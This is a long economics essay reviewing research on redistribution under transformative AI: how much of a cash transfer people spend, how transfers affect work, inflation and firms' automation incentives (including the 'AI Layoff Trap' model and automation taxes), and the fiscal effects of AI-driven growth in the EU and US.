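*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) examines such policies when AI can do every economically valuable task better than people. In its model, output requires both physical capital and thinking. People or AI can supply the thinking, but neither can replace the machines, data centres and robots that act on it. As long as AI is a tool, or can do only some essential tasks, human labour remains scarce and keeps a stable share of income, but that share falls towards zero once AI can do all the essential tasks.

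The share of income going to AI software also falls towards zero. A developer can copy software onto as much hardware as exists, so hardware becomes the bottleneck and its owners collect nearly all the income. A tax on AI services, such as a charge on the text a model processes, could at first reduce inequality more than a general capital tax because ownership of AI companies is so concentrated, but it would raise little in the long run. Taxes on capital, including computing hardware and robots, would continue to reduce inequality if the government paid the proceeds out equally and raised the payment in line with capital income. Taxes on consumption would also reduce inequality, though by less.

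The paper also favours universal basic capital, which gives every citizen a claim they can't sell on a share of capital income. The payment grows automatically with the capital stock, and owners have no tax to avoid. With a tax-funded income, owners would have a reason to lobby for payments that grow more slowly than their profits.

Growiec and colleagues also conclude that a basic income by itself is neutral for inequality, so its effect depends entirely on how the government funds it. That is true only of absolute gaps. If one person has 10 and another has 90, giving each of them 50 leaves the gap at 80 but reduces the ratio from 9 to 1 to about 2.3 to 1. Funding still matters, because the money has to come from someone.

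Their framework describes how income is distributed but specifies almost nothing about how households save and spend, so it can't show whether the economy would run short of buyers. It does help show how long a given tax would keep working. Many tax bases could fund a transfer that makes up for a three-percentage-point fall in the labour share, but if wages nearly disappeared, only income from physical capital would be large enough to replace them.

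### How much of a payment people spend

The arithmetic assumes that workers spend 90% of what they receive. The largest test of cash payments came during the pandemic, when the US government sent most households three rounds of payments: about $300 billion in spring 2020, $150 billion the following winter and just over $400 billion in spring 2021. *Economic Impact Payments and Household Spending during the Pandemic* (Parker, Schild and colleagues, 2022) used the government's consumer survey to compare similar households that did and didn't receive a payment, or that received different amounts relative to their usual spending.

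Households spent an estimated 24% of the money within the three-month period in which it arrived. When the following three months are included, the estimates rise to roughly 45% for the first round and 60% for the second, though these are imprecise. The third round had almost no measured effect on spending. Households under-reported the later payments in the survey, so the true figures for those rounds may be higher. Three studies of bank-account data found that people spent between 25% and 66% of the first payment within weeks, but these data often cover poorer households and can count a debt repayment as spending.

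How much people say they spent depends heavily on the question. Coibion and colleagues, writing on VoxEU, found that only 15% of recipients said they had spent or would spend most of the payment, while 52% mostly paid off debt. On average, respondents said they spent about 40% of it. Figures cited by the Tax Foundation show that 84% of households with incomes below $50,000 said they spent their first payment, compared with 56% of those above $200,000.

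These rates come from an unusual time. Shops and restaurants were closed, and about 145 million payments went out when 22 million people had lost jobs. People may also spread a single payment over several years, unlike a regular one. The differences between households are more useful. In the first round, those with less than $2,000 in accessible savings spent at about two and a half times the rate of the middle group, and those with more than $12,500 spent almost none of their payment. Parker and colleagues conclude that payments aimed at people with few savings would raise demand faster. They also point out that when a government buys goods and services itself, the whole amount counts as spending at once.

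A trial by the research group OpenResearch is closer to a basic income. From November 2020, it gave $1,000 a month for three years to 1,000 randomly chosen low-income people aged 21 to 40 in Illinois and Texas, and $50 a month to 2,000 others for comparison. Bartik, Rhodes and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Unconditional Cash Transfers on Consumption and Household Balance Sheets*, found that the extra $950 raised measured spending by about $310 a month, mostly on food, rent and transport. Recipients earned about $210 a month less. Their savings rose by $30 a month and their debts by $60, so they didn't become richer. These changes leave nearly half of the $950 unaccounted for.

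People tend to forget purchases more than they misstate their income, so most of the missing money was probably spent. After adjusting for this in their revised version, Bartik and colleagues estimate that recipients spent 56% to 74% of the transfer. At 65%, the middle of that range, a tax-funded payment to workers would have to be 17.1 instead of 10. The 17.1 may be too high in a slump. Much of the unspent part made up for recipients' lower earnings, and when many people are looking for work, someone else can take the hours a recipient gives up and spend the wages.

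The evidence on owners' spending is more divided. *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026) uses Federal Reserve estimates that the top fifth of earners spend 0.8 cents of each extra dollar of wealth, compared with 7.5 cents for everyone else. If AI profits reach owners mainly as higher share prices, taxing those gains would reduce spending very little.

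The annual dividend that Alaska pays every resident from its oil wealth suggests the opposite pattern. Kueng (2018), in *Excess Sensitivity of High-Income Consumers*, found that people spent 25% of it on everyday goods and services within three months, and that high-income households with plenty of savings spent more than half. But Peck (2023), in *When Governments Send Money, Do People Still Work?*, puts the dividend at around $2,000 a person. A rich household may spend a sum that size without much thought and still save most of a large rise in its investment income. If owners did spend half of their extra income, the shift of 10 would reduce spending by only 4, and a transfer of 10 would still reverse that loss.

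### Whether people work less

Cash also affects how much people work. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024), a revised analysis of the OpenResearch trial, found that the transfer lowered labour market participation by 3.9 percentage points. Recipients and their partners each worked one to two hours less a week. For each dollar received, the household's other income fell by 29 cents. Most of the freed time went to leisure, and recipients didn't find better jobs.

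Other pilots give mixed results. *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots* (2026), a review from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, covers 30 randomised US trials with published employment results. On average the payments raised employment by 0.8 percentage points, but in the four largest trials they lowered it by 3.2 points. The large trials deserve more weight because most of the others were small and lost many participants. *Basic income and labor supply* (Bernhard, Bohmann and colleagues, 2025) shows that, in theory, a basic income could either raise or lower employment when people have to search for work.

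All these trials paid a few people in a large economy, so they can't show what happens when everyone's customers have more money, but Alaska's dividend can. Jones and Marinescu (2022), in *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers*, compared Alaska with a weighted combination of other states that resembled it before the payments began in 1982. The dividend had no effect on total employment, though part-time work rose by 1.8 percentage points. They think some people worked less, but the extra spending created enough jobs to offset this. Employment did better in businesses that sell locally than in those that sell elsewhere, which supports their explanation.

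Alaska's dividend is the best evidence that a lasting universal payment can raise demand for labour, but it doesn't show the effect of taxing owners to fund one. Oil money pays for the dividend, so Alaskans didn't have to give up spending to fund it. The dividend is also much smaller than a payment that replaced lost wages would be.

A few people leaving the job market does little harm when firms are short of customers, because the number of jobs then limits employment. At full employment, the same departures lower output.

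### More output or higher prices

Extra spending raises output when there are idle workers and equipment to meet it. Otherwise it raises prices, unless the central bank raises interest rates, which reduces other spending. In early 2021, the American Rescue Plan added $1.9 trillion to a US economy that needed about $650 billion, according to a comparison by the economist Jason Furman cited by the Mercatus Center. Inflation reached about 8% the following year.

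Economists have tried several ways to separate the payments' effect on inflation from that of broken supply chains and expensive energy. Jordà, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Why Is U.S. Inflation Higher than in Other Countries?*, compared countries that gave households a lot of support with countries that gave less. They attribute about 3 percentage points of US inflation at the end of 2021 to income support, with wide uncertainty, but add that without it the economy might have slipped into deflation. Fortune (2023) reports a St. Louis Fed estimate of 2.6 points out of the 7.9% inflation in February 2022. An earlier San Francisco Fed paper put the rescue plan's contribution in 2021 at 0.3 points, according to Fox Business' *Biden's stimulus plan fueling inflation surge, San Francisco Fed analysis shows*.

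*Do Deficits Cause Inflation?* (Hazell and Hobler, 2024) has the cleanest design. In January 2021 the Democrats unexpectedly won both Senate seats in Georgia, which gave them the votes for a large stimulus. Investment banks' reports imply that the result raised expected deficits by 2.1% of GDP. Over the same days, the prices of inflation-linked financial contracts implied that investors raised their forecast of the price level in two years by 0.39%. Each extra 1% of GDP in deficits therefore raised expected prices by about 0.19%. At that rate, the whole stimulus of 13% of GDP would have raised prices by 2.5%, about a third of the inflation of 2021 and 2022. This estimate is accurate only if investors judged the effect correctly, and Hazell and Hobler argue that investors probably underestimated it.

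At the same rate, a borrowed transfer of 6.7% of GDP would raise prices by about 1.3% over two years. But the size of the increase depends on the central bank. Short-term interest rates didn't react to the Georgia result, so interest rates after inflation fell, which added to the pressure on prices. This is the closest recent evidence of what happens when a central bank accommodates a large transfer. Sumner, in *Fiscal shocks, inflation and the Lucas Critique*, thinks today's Federal Reserve would be far more likely to offset larger deficits with tighter money. Transfers would then cause less inflation, but they would also raise output less.

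A tax-funded transfer can cause inflation too, because moving 10 from owners to workers adds 6 to spending even though the budget stays balanced. With US unemployment low and inflation already high in late 2026, a large programme begun now would probably raise prices or interest rates more than output. It would help output much more if AI had left many people without work and the central bank had little room to cut rates.

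Even then, the effect on prices would depend on what people buy. In 2021 households spent heavily on goods that factories couldn't make fast enough, according to the study Fortune reports. Displaced office workers would spend part of their payments on rent and medical care. If AI had made their old work cheap without increasing the supply of homes or nurses, rents and medical prices could rise while many people were still unemployed.

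## Do transfers change how fast firms automate?

The calculations so far worked out the transfer needed for a given amount of automation, but a transfer might also change how much firms automate. In *The AI Layoff Trap* (March 2026), Brett Hemenway Falk and Gerry Tsoukalas conclude that neither a universal basic income nor a tax on profits would change firms' decisions about how much to automate. Of the policies they examine, only a tax on automation itself fully corrects those decisions. Their model covers a single period, so it determines how far firms automate, not how quickly.

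### How competition leads firms to automate too much

The model describes one sector of identical, competing firms. People do all the tasks at first, and each firm chooses what share to automate with AI. Automating a task saves the firm money, but the worker who did it loses income and buys less from every firm in the sector. If there are seven firms, the one that automates loses only a seventh of those sales, and its rivals lose the rest.

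| Symbol | Meaning | Worked case |
|---|---|---|
| N | Number of firms | 7 |
| w | Wage for one task | 1 |
| c | Cost of AI for one task | 0.30 |
| s = w − c | Saving from automating a task | 0.70 |
| λ | Share of workers' income that they spend in this sector | 0.5 |
| η | Share of lost pay that displaced workers recover, from new jobs or benefits | 0.30 |
| ℓ = λ × (1 − η) × w | Sales the whole sector loses per automated task | 0.35 |
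| k | How steeply the cost of installing AI rises | 1 |

Firms automate the easiest tasks first. Installing AI for the next task costs k times the share of tasks already automated, so a firm that has automated 20% of its tasks pays 0.20 to automate one more. It stops when this cost has risen to the saving minus its own share of the lost sales:

share each firm automates = (s − ℓ ÷ N) ÷ k

If the firms chose together, to make their total profit as large as possible, they would count all of the lost sales:

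joint optimum = (s − ℓ) ÷ k

The share of tasks each firm automates exceeds the joint optimum by ℓ × (1 − 1 ÷ N) ÷ k. In the worked case, each firm counts only 0.05 of the 0.35 in lost sales, so it automates 65% of its tasks rather than the jointly optimal 35%.

Both workers and owners are worse off at 65% automation than at the joint optimum of 35%. Workers' income is 54.5% of what it was before AI, compared with 75.5% at the optimum. Owners still gain from AI, but only 0.016 per task instead of 0.061. A firm that cut back to 35% by itself would lose 0.045 per task, while its six rivals would gain a combined 0.09. Firms could agree to automate less, but each would earn more by breaking the agreement.

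The gap grows with the number of firms. A monopolist bears the whole loss of sales and automates only 35% of tasks. Two firms would automate 52.5%, and a very large number of firms close to 70%. If AI is only slightly cheaper than people, owners can end up worse off than before AI existed. At an AI cost of 0.80 per task, the joint optimum would be no automation, but each firm would still automate 15% of its tasks.

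An automation tax, charged on each task a firm moves from workers to machines, can close the gap. In the worked case, the tax would be 0.30 per task, which equals the six-sevenths of the lost sales that fall on rivals. Economists call a charge that equals the harm done to others a Pigouvian tax. Each firm would then stop automating at 35%. Owners come out ahead only if the government returns the revenue to them. If the government spends it on displaced workers instead, each layoff reduces sales by less and the tax can be lower. Falk and Tsoukalas suggest income payments at first and retraining in the longer run, which would let the tax shrink as people found new work.

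### Which payments enter a firm's decision

The paper's formulas give these results for the worked case:

| Policy | Tasks automated | Joint optimum | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 35% | 30 |
| Basic income of any size | 65% | 35% | 30 |
| Profit tax at any rate below 100% | 65% | 35% | 30 |
| Workers receive all profits | 61% | 35% | 26 |
| Public payments replace half of displaced workers' remaining loss | 67.5% | 52.5% | 15 |
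| Tax of 0.30 per automated task | 35% | 35% | 0 |

A basic income adds the same amount to sales however much firms automate, so automating one more task still saves the firm 0.70 and costs it 0.05 in sales. A profit tax doesn't change the firm's choice either. If the government takes 30% of profits, the firm keeps 70% however much it automates, so the choice that gives the highest profit before tax also gives the highest profit after it.

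Payments to displaced workers make firms automate slightly more, because they reduce the sales lost with each layoff. A firm's own share of that loss falls from 0.05 to 0.025. The gap halves because automation now does less harm and more of it is worthwhile. Severance pay has the opposite effect because the employer pays it. At 0.30 per task, it would reduce the firm's saving to 0.40 and cut automation to about 37%.

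Falk and Tsoukalas caution that their result applies to the basic income in their model and not necessarily to other designs. The wage in the model stays at 1 however much the government pays out. In the OpenResearch trial, recipients worked somewhat less. If a basic income forced employers to raise pay by 10% to keep their staff, firms in the worked case would automate 74.5% of tasks.

The result for profit taxes is also narrow, because it assumes that firms can deduct every cost of automating. That is roughly true of a subscription to an AI service. But tax systems often make companies spread the deduction for equipment over several years, and the return that shareholders expect on a data centre is usually not deductible. An actual profit tax could therefore slow automation and other investment.

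A transfer can also slow automation if an employer loses it by automating. Suppose the government paid firms 0.30 for every task they left to a person. Automating a task would then mean giving up 0.30, so firms would again stop at 35%. This subsidy isn't among the policies in the paper, but it affects the firm's choice exactly as the tax does. It would cost an average of 0.195 per task in the sector, whereas the tax would raise 0.105. In the model, a profit tax could pay for the subsidy without affecting automation. Fornaro and Wolf's employment subsidy is a much smaller version of the same policy.

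### What the result depends on

The gap is proportional to λ, the share of income that workers spend in their own sector. A sector that receives half of its workers' spending must be a large part of the consumer economy. But Falk and Tsoukalas suggest looking for the effect in narrow industries, such as customer support, software services and the back offices of financial firms. Call-centre workers buy hardly any call-centre services. If they spent 1% of their income in their own sector, the gap would be 0.6 percentage points instead of 30, and nearly all of the lost sales would fall on other industries.

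Falk and Tsoukalas consider their single-sector model conservative, because layoffs in one industry reduce sales in many others. But a model of the whole economy would also have to count the spending that automation creates, since owners and AI suppliers are customers too. In the basic model, neither group spends any of its earnings in the sector. *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories* made a similar objection to Citrini's memo, which generalized from one company to the whole economy and ignored the demand that cheaper services create. A central bank may also be able to replace some of the missing demand.

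The paper extends its model to address several objections of this kind. In one extension, owners spend part of their profits in the sector. If they spent half, firms in the worked case would automate 61% of tasks instead of 65%, and the joint optimum would stay at 35%. The gap narrows only slightly because most of the spending from one firm's profits still goes to its rivals.

Falling wages make a bigger difference, because they reduce what a firm saves by automating. In the paper's example, wages fall by half a percent for each percentage point of automation. Firms then automate 44% of tasks, compared with a joint optimum of 26%, but the people who keep their jobs earn 22% less. More productive AI widens the gap, because each firm also automates to take customers from its rivals, and these gains cancel out when every firm does the same. New firms entering the market don't close the gap.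 A basic income could widen it by raising profits and attracting more firms, each of which would bear a smaller share of the harm.

The weakest part of the argument is its measure of welfare. In the basic model, AI and people produce the same amount per task, so the sector's output never falls. When displaced workers buy less, firms lower prices rather than cut production as they would in an economy-wide slump, and customers who kept their incomes buy what the displaced workers no longer can. Part of what owners lose is therefore a gain to other buyers, which the paper leaves out because it measures welfare in money. Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge, when they discuss more productive AI, that this measure understates how much people can consume. Still, lower prices would be little help to the workers, since moving from 35% to 65% automation cuts their income by 28%.

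The worked case also contains a stronger reason to think that firms automate too much, which is that the wage they save is far more than the worker could earn elsewhere. This would lead to too much automation even if demand were plentiful. Suppose the 0.30 that displaced workers recover is pay from new jobs and reflects what they produce there. Replacing a worker then uses 0.30 of AI and frees labour worth 0.30, so the economy gains nothing, although the firm saves 0.70.

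If displaced workers quickly moved into better-paid jobs, firms would instead automate too slowly, according to *New BU Research Reveals an “AI Layoff Trap”*, Boston University's press release about the paper. Falk and Tsoukalas think this is unlikely, because AI may learn the new jobs before the workers can move into them. Evidence from past layoffs partly supports them, since people who lost jobs often suffered large and lasting falls in earnings. But they describe their finding as a structural vulnerability, not an active crisis. They suggest detecting it by checking whether profits fall during mass layoffs in industries with many competing firms. Standard models of competition predict that profits should rise, because the technology cuts costs.

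An automation tax also requires the government to measure automation. An employee who quietly gives most of their work to an AI agent still counts as one employee, and a new company that never hired anyone has no displaced workers to count. *Welfare-Opaque Income* (2026) adds this hidden delegation to income tax theory, which already assumes that governments can't observe people's abilities. Falk and Tsoukalas reply that a tax authority can demand payroll and purchasing records, and that even an inaccurate tax would help. The loss rises with the square of the gap between the actual tax and the right one, so a tax half the right size would remove three-quarters of the loss.

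By the same arithmetic, setting the tax too high is dangerous. If workers spent 25% of their income in the sector instead of 50%, the right tax would be 0.15, and a tax of 0.30 would do as much harm as no tax. The 50% figure is an illustration, not an estimate.

### The case for leaving production untaxed

Some critics think a tax is too mild. Unpopular Front's *Marx Keynes and AI* compares the model to Karl Marx's idea that competition forces firms into choices that damage the system they depend on, and concludes that society should decide collectively how quickly to automate. But an older argument in economics is that methods of production should not be taxed at all.

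This argument comes from Diamond and Mirrlees, in *Optimal Taxation and Public Production I* (1971). They considered a government that can't redistribute income perfectly and has to raise money through taxes that distort people's choices. They proved that, under certain conditions, such a government should still let firms produce as efficiently as possible. It should tax what people buy and earn, but not the intermediate goods that firms buy from one another. An AI service that a company uses to make its own product is an intermediate good.

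The reason is that a tax on an intermediate good ends up in the price of the final product. The government could raise the same money by taxing the final product, without pushing firms towards a more expensive way of making it. Suppose a firm can prepare a set of accounts with 100 of labour or 80 of AI. A tax of 30 on the AI makes the firm choose labour, so the government collects nothing and the accounts cost 20 more to produce. A tax of 10 on the finished accounts would raise revenue, and the firm would still use AI. Schmitt-Grohé and Uribe (2026) derive the same rule in *Optimal Intermediate Good Taxation* for an economy in which one sector supplies another. *Optimal Inefficient Production* describes the theorem as the theoretical basis for free trade and for taxing all sectors of production equally.

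AI could break several of the theorem's conditions. One is that firms earn no untaxed profit above the competitive return. AI developers might earn such profit, known as AI rent, by controlling models, data or scarce computing power. Another is that prices adjust until every market clears. In the example, replacing the accountant saves 20 only if the accountant finds other work worth about 100. Falk and Tsoukalas assume that most displaced workers don't find such work, which is the main reason they reach a different conclusion.

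But a broken condition doesn't by itself justify an automation tax. If the problem is AI rent, a government could tax the rent directly. If the tax system already favours machines over people, it could reduce taxes on labour. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) cites a 2020 study in which Acemoglu and colleagues argue that the US system does favour machines and has caused inefficiently high levels of automation. If they are right, making taxes more neutral would both slow automation and raise efficiency.

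### Temporary taxes and small ones

The theorem also assumes that a government can tax each kind of labour at its own rate. Real income taxes generally don't distinguish between a bookkeeper's wage and a plumber's. A tax on machines can partly make up for this by supporting the wages of workers who compete with them. For this reason, Jacquet and Lehmann list AI and robotics, which change how unequal incomes are before tax, among the developments that call the theorem into question. Economists who have calculated the best robot tax on these grounds mostly find that it should be temporary or small.

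Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2022), in *Should Robots Be Taxed?*, found that falling automation costs could cause a massive rise in inequality under the current US tax system. In their model, it is best to tax robots while today's routine workers, who can no longer change occupations, are still working. Once they have retired, the best tax is zero, because younger people have chosen their occupations knowing what robots can do. But if AI spread to new occupations every few years, each generation would include people who had trained for work that machines later took over, and the reason for the tax would remain.

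Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI*, recommend the opposite order, with AI subsidised first and taxed later. Their model has cognitive and manual workers, and a government that wants to redistribute between them without encouraging the better-paid group to work less. As long as cognitive workers earn more, AI narrows the pay gap and makes this redistribution easier, so the government should subsidise it. Once AI has reduced cognitive workers' pay so far that they consider manual jobs, the government should tax AI and subsidise manual work and traditional machinery. Adding a basic income changes neither result. The model has no separate class of owners, so it doesn't address a shift of income from wages to profits.

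Costinot and Werning, in *Robots, Trade, and Luddism*, derived formulas for calculating the best tax on robots from evidence on how robots affect different workers' pay. MIT's *Should we tax robots?* puts that tax at 1% to 3.7% of a robot's value, given current US income taxes. Costinot and Werning also found that the best tax may fall as automation spreads, even while inequality rises.

The tax in Falk and Tsoukalas's worked case is much larger, at 0.30 per task, and would double the price of AI. It is meant to address lost sales, whereas Costinot and Werning's tax addresses unequal pay. On the evidence from industrial robots, unequal pay justifies only a small tax. The case for a large one depends on displaced workers remaining without comparable work and on nobody else making up for their lost spending.

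## Would growth from AI pay for the transfers at today's tax rates?

If AI makes an economy larger, its government collects more tax at the same tax rates. *AI and the Economy* (2026) describes a "virtuous cycle" in which growth raises revenue, revenue pays for public goods, and these help the economy grow further. If revenue grew fast enough, a government could fund transfers without a new tax on owners.

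Revenue also depends on who earns the extra income. Suppose the government in the economy with output of 100 taxes wages at 37% and capital income at 20%, roughly the average rates in the European Union. From wages of 60 and capital income of 40, it collects 30.2. AI then raises output to 110, while the labour share falls from 60% to 55%. Wages rise to 60.5, capital income to 49.5 and revenue to 32.3. The government has 2.1 more to spend, but its revenue has fallen from 30.2% of output to 29.4%. If its commitments have grown by 10% too, it is 0.9 short.

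In this example, revenue would fall in money terms only if the labour share dropped to about 44%. The think tank ITIF (2026) modelled the same kind of threshold for the United States and considers such a fall highly unlikely, because it expects most displaced workers to move into new jobs. That may be right, but a budget can get into trouble long before revenue falls.

### A European budget after automation

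Bastani, Graetz and colleagues, in *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure*, calculated how automation would change government deficits in the EU. They start from a budget identity in which every item is a share of value added, meaning the economy's output before consumption taxes:

deficit = public services − tax on wages − tax on capital income − tax on consumption − everything else

"Everything else" is other taxes minus cash benefits and remaining spending, and they assume that it grows in line with the economy. The deficit leaves out interest on government debt. With the EU's 2023 tax rates held constant, the identity gives:

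change in deficit = 1.196 × change in public services' share − 0.174 × change in labour share

The labour share affects revenue through the tax-base channel. Governments take 37.0% of wages and 19.6% of capital income, so each point of income that moves from wages to capital reduces revenue by 0.174 points. Public services count slightly more than one for one because households pay consumption tax on what they buy, but not on free schooling or health care.

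Automation can also make public services relatively expensive, an effect economists call Baumol's cost disease. Labour accounts for 78% of value added in public services, compared with 46% in the private sector. When automation raises wages throughout the economy, schools and hospitals have to pay more too, and they have fewer machines to offset the higher wages.

In the main scenario, machines take over an extra 5% of private-sector tasks and 2.5% of public-service tasks, initially saving 20% on each task. Wages rise by 2.8% and capital income by 23%. If governments provide the services that households want at their higher incomes, about 11% more, output grows by 12% but the deficit still worsens by 0.87% of value added. Nearly all of the worsening comes from the tax base, as the labour share falls by about 4.5 points. Cost disease adds less than 0.1 points. For comparison, the European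 Commission expects ageing to add 1.2% of GDP to public spending between 2022 and 2070.

If governments instead freeze public services, providing the same number of school places and hospital treatments as before, output grows by 14%, private consumption rises by 17%, and the deficit shrinks by 1.54 points. Services could grow by up to 7.3% without increasing the deficit.

Growth can therefore free up money for transfers only if public services shrink as a share of the economy, and even then it doesn't free up much. In the frozen case, workers' share of income falls by about 5 points, and paying them that amount would cost more than three times what the government saves.

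Automating public services faster doesn't help the budget either if the supply of those services rises with demand. The deficit worsens by 0.83 points when only the private sector automates and by 0.92 points when the public sector automates equally. Services become cheaper to provide, but the extra income goes to lightly taxed capital, and households want more services as the economy grows.

The result varies mainly with the gap between a country's tax rates on wages and capital income. If services follow demand, the deficit worsens by 1.43% of value added in Slovakia, where the gap is 29 points, by 0.86% in Germany (17.5 points), and by 0.42% in the Netherlands (7 points). Greece ranks second, but this depends on counting self-employed people's earnings as capital income. When Bastani and colleagues treated two-thirds of those earnings as wages, Greece dropped to 23rd of the 27 countries.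 In every country, the deficit worsens if services follow demand and improves if governments freeze them.

Slower growth in cash benefits could provide the saving instead. These benefits equal 17.6% of EU value added, and the main results assume that they keep pace with the economy. If they rose only with prices, their share would fall by 2.0 points, and if they rose with wages, by 1.5 points. Either would more than cover the 0.87. But pensioners and unemployed people would then fall behind everyone else, which is the opposite of using AI's gains to support them.

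### If foreigners own the machines

In the case described so far, EU residents own all the capital and pay tax on what it earns. Bastani and colleagues also considered a case in which foreign investors pay for all the equipment and AI systems that automation adds, leaving residents with about 80% of the capital in use.

| Who owns the added capital | Change in deficit if services follow demand | Change in deficit if services are frozen |
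|---|---|---|
| Residents | +0.87 | −1.54 |
| Foreigners, taxed only in their home country | +2.9 | +2.9 |
| Foreigners, taxed where the capital operates | +0.8 | +0.2 |
| Nobody, because the capital stock can't grow | +0.47 | −0.34 |

*Percentage points of value added, EU-27, main scenario.*

The favourable case becomes unfavourable if foreigners own the capital. Owners abroad spend their profits abroad, so the EU loses consumption tax on them, and if only their home country taxes the profits, it loses the capital tax as well. Freezing services then makes almost no difference, because residents' incomes grow only through wages, so they would hardly demand more services anyway. Taxing the capital where it operates recovers most of the loss, though governments may find it hard to tax AI profits this way.

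In the last row, firms can't obtain more capital, a case Bastani and colleagues suggest reading as the short run. Output barely grows, and wages fall by 9% to 10% as displaced workers compete for the remaining tasks. The effects on the deficit are smaller but don't change direction.

The model's most important omission is unemployment. It assumes that everyone a machine replaces finds other work, so the budget never has to support them. By a rough calculation, if 2% of EU workers were idle and drew benefits worth half their pay, the benefits and lost wage taxes would cost about 0.9% of value added, as much as the entire effect in the main scenario. The model also leaves out new kinds of work and a progressive income tax, which would collect a larger share of wages as they rose.

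### US projections

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which makes the official forecasts for Congress, assumes that AI will raise growth in total factor productivity by only 0.1 percentage points a year over the coming decade. Total factor productivity is the output that businesses get from a given amount of labour and capital. The extra growth would make GDP about 1% larger in 2036. At the share of GDP collected in taxes in CBO's *The Budget and Economic Outlook* (2026), that would bring in roughly $80 billion that year, or $25 a month for each US adult. CBO's forecast already includes this revenue, and the latest update, reported in *CBO projects soaring federal deficits and record debt, sounding fiscal alarm* (2026), still shows the deficit reaching 6.7% of GDP in 2036.

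The Trump administration assumes growth of 3% a year, against CBO's 1.8%, according to AEI's *The Congressional Budget Office’s Updated Projections* (2026). An opinion article, the Washington Examiner's *Can AI avert the impending federal budget crisis?* (2026), attributes part of this assumption to AI and notes that the assumption helps the administration project that the deficit will halve over ten years.

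Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026), in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, used CBO's methods to test larger effects. If AI adds half a point a year to productivity growth and everyone's income rises in proportion, GDP is 16% larger after 30 years. Federal debt, which CBO expects to reach 175% of GDP by then, is 39 percentage points lower. Revenue rises by only 0.14% of GDP. As in the European result, most of the improvement, about 30 of the 39 points, comes from spending growing more slowly than the economy, partly because Social Security raises existing pensions with prices rather than incomes. They warn that the improvement may be partly illusory, because Congress has generally kept revenue and most spending outside the largest benefit programmes stable relative to GDP.

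A shift of income to the rich doesn't always reduce US revenue. If the top fifth of earners receive all the gains, in the usual mix of wages and capital income, debt falls by 49 points instead of 39, because they pay an average federal tax rate of 25.9%, compared with 20.6% for all households. Revenue is lower when the gains go to capital alone, which Dynan and colleagues estimate the government would tax at about 15%. In their most extreme scenario, AI adds a full point a year to productivity growth, twice the increase in the previous scenario, and all the extra income goes to capital. Debt again falls by 49 points, compared with 94 under the usual mix of income.

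The effective tax rate on capital is low even though the US taxes corporate profits at 21% and capital gains at up to 23.8%. Shareholders pay tax on gains only when they sell, heirs escape tax on gains made before they inherit, and companies can deduct much of what they invest. Axios' *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem* (2026) adds that Americans hold much of their capital in tax-protected accounts.

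Projections over a shorter period show the same pattern. In *How Potential AI Futures Would Play Out in the Current Tax System*, Iselin and Nunn (2026) estimate that rapid AI growth could add up to $216 billion to federal revenue by 2030, or about $67 a month per adult. The gain could be roughly half that if income shifts to capital, according to Business Report's *AI could boost the economy, but can it help fix America's debt?* Fortune (2026) reported in May that an earlier study from the same group, the Budget Lab at Yale, found that AI could reverse the rise in US debt, but only if the government did not support displaced workers.

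Harris, Mehrotra and Overcash (2026) found in *Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US?* that a once-in-a-generation rise in productivity could cut the annual deficit from about 6% of GDP to 2%, but that effects specific to AI could offset more than half of the gain. These effects include support for displaced workers, the shift to capital income, higher interest rates, an arms race in military AI, and longer lives, which would mean more years of pensions and medical care.

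The gloomiest figures are in *When AI Grows the Economy but Shrinks the Tax Base*, by Ieong, Saputra and colleagues, which simulates an average rich country over ten years. Revenue was roughly flat in the best of its six scenarios and 15% lower in the worst. Adding support for displaced workers raised the worst-case loss to 28%. The paper describes ways of losing revenue that most US studies leave out, such as profits that go to AI companies abroad and untaxed gains to consumers from free services. Ieong and colleagues don't offer these results as predictions, and a country that is home to large AI companies would probably do better.

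### What a basic income would cost

These sums are small beside the cost of a universal basic income. Fortune (2026) reported in September that Kent Smetters, director of the Penn Wharton Budget Model, put the cost of a single $5,000 payment to every US adult at $1.35 trillion, which implies about 270 million adults. Paying each of them $1,000 a month would cost $3.24 trillion a year, more than the $2.75 trillion that the federal government expects to collect in individual income tax in 2026.

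| Monthly payment | Yearly cost | Share of GDP | Rise needed in all federal taxes, or in GDP at today's tax share | Rise needed in GDP if capital receives all of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $250 | $0.81 trillion | 2.5% | 14% | 17% |
| $500 | $1.62 trillion | 5.1% | 29% | 34% |
| $1,000 | $3.24 trillion | 10.1% | 58% | 68% |

The growth figures assume that the government collects 17.5% of GDP in revenue, as CBO forecasts, or 15% of the extra income if it all goes to capital. They also assume that the government spends all the additional revenue on the payment, and that the payment grows only as fast as the economy would have without AI. In the half-point scenario, it would take nearly 30 years before the government could afford $250 a month. In the full-point scenario, GDP after 30 years would be 35% larger than without AI, just enough for $500 a month. If the economy grew by 15% a year,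 as in the extreme scenario of Korinek, Jones and colleagues, the government could afford $1,000 a month within about five years.

The money for transfers is least likely to be available when demand is too low. In the slump Fornaro and Wolf describe, workers needed a transfer of 3% of output, or about $300 a month for each US adult. But output had fallen by 7%, which would reduce federal revenue by 1.2% of GDP at the US ratio of federal taxes to GDP.

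The gross cost overstates how much a basic income redistributes, because most recipients would also pay some of the tax that funds it. If the government added a flat tax on incomes totaling two-thirds of GDP, a rate of about 15% would raise the $3.24 trillion. Someone with an income of $80,000 would receive $12,000 and pay the same amount in tax. Someone with $30,000 would gain a net $7,500, and someone with $200,000 would lose $18,000. If the top tenth of Americans receive half of all income before tax, as Levy estimates, they would pay half of the tax and receive a tenth of the payments. The net transfer from them to everyone else would be 40% of the gross cost, or about 4% of GDP.

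A government could reduce the net cost further, probably to below 3% of GDP, by recovering 50 cents of the payment for each dollar of other income. But then nobody with an income above $24,000 would gain anything, and low-paid workers would keep less than half of each extra dollar they earned. Cutting existing benefits would also save money, at the expense of the older, disabled and poor people who now receive them.

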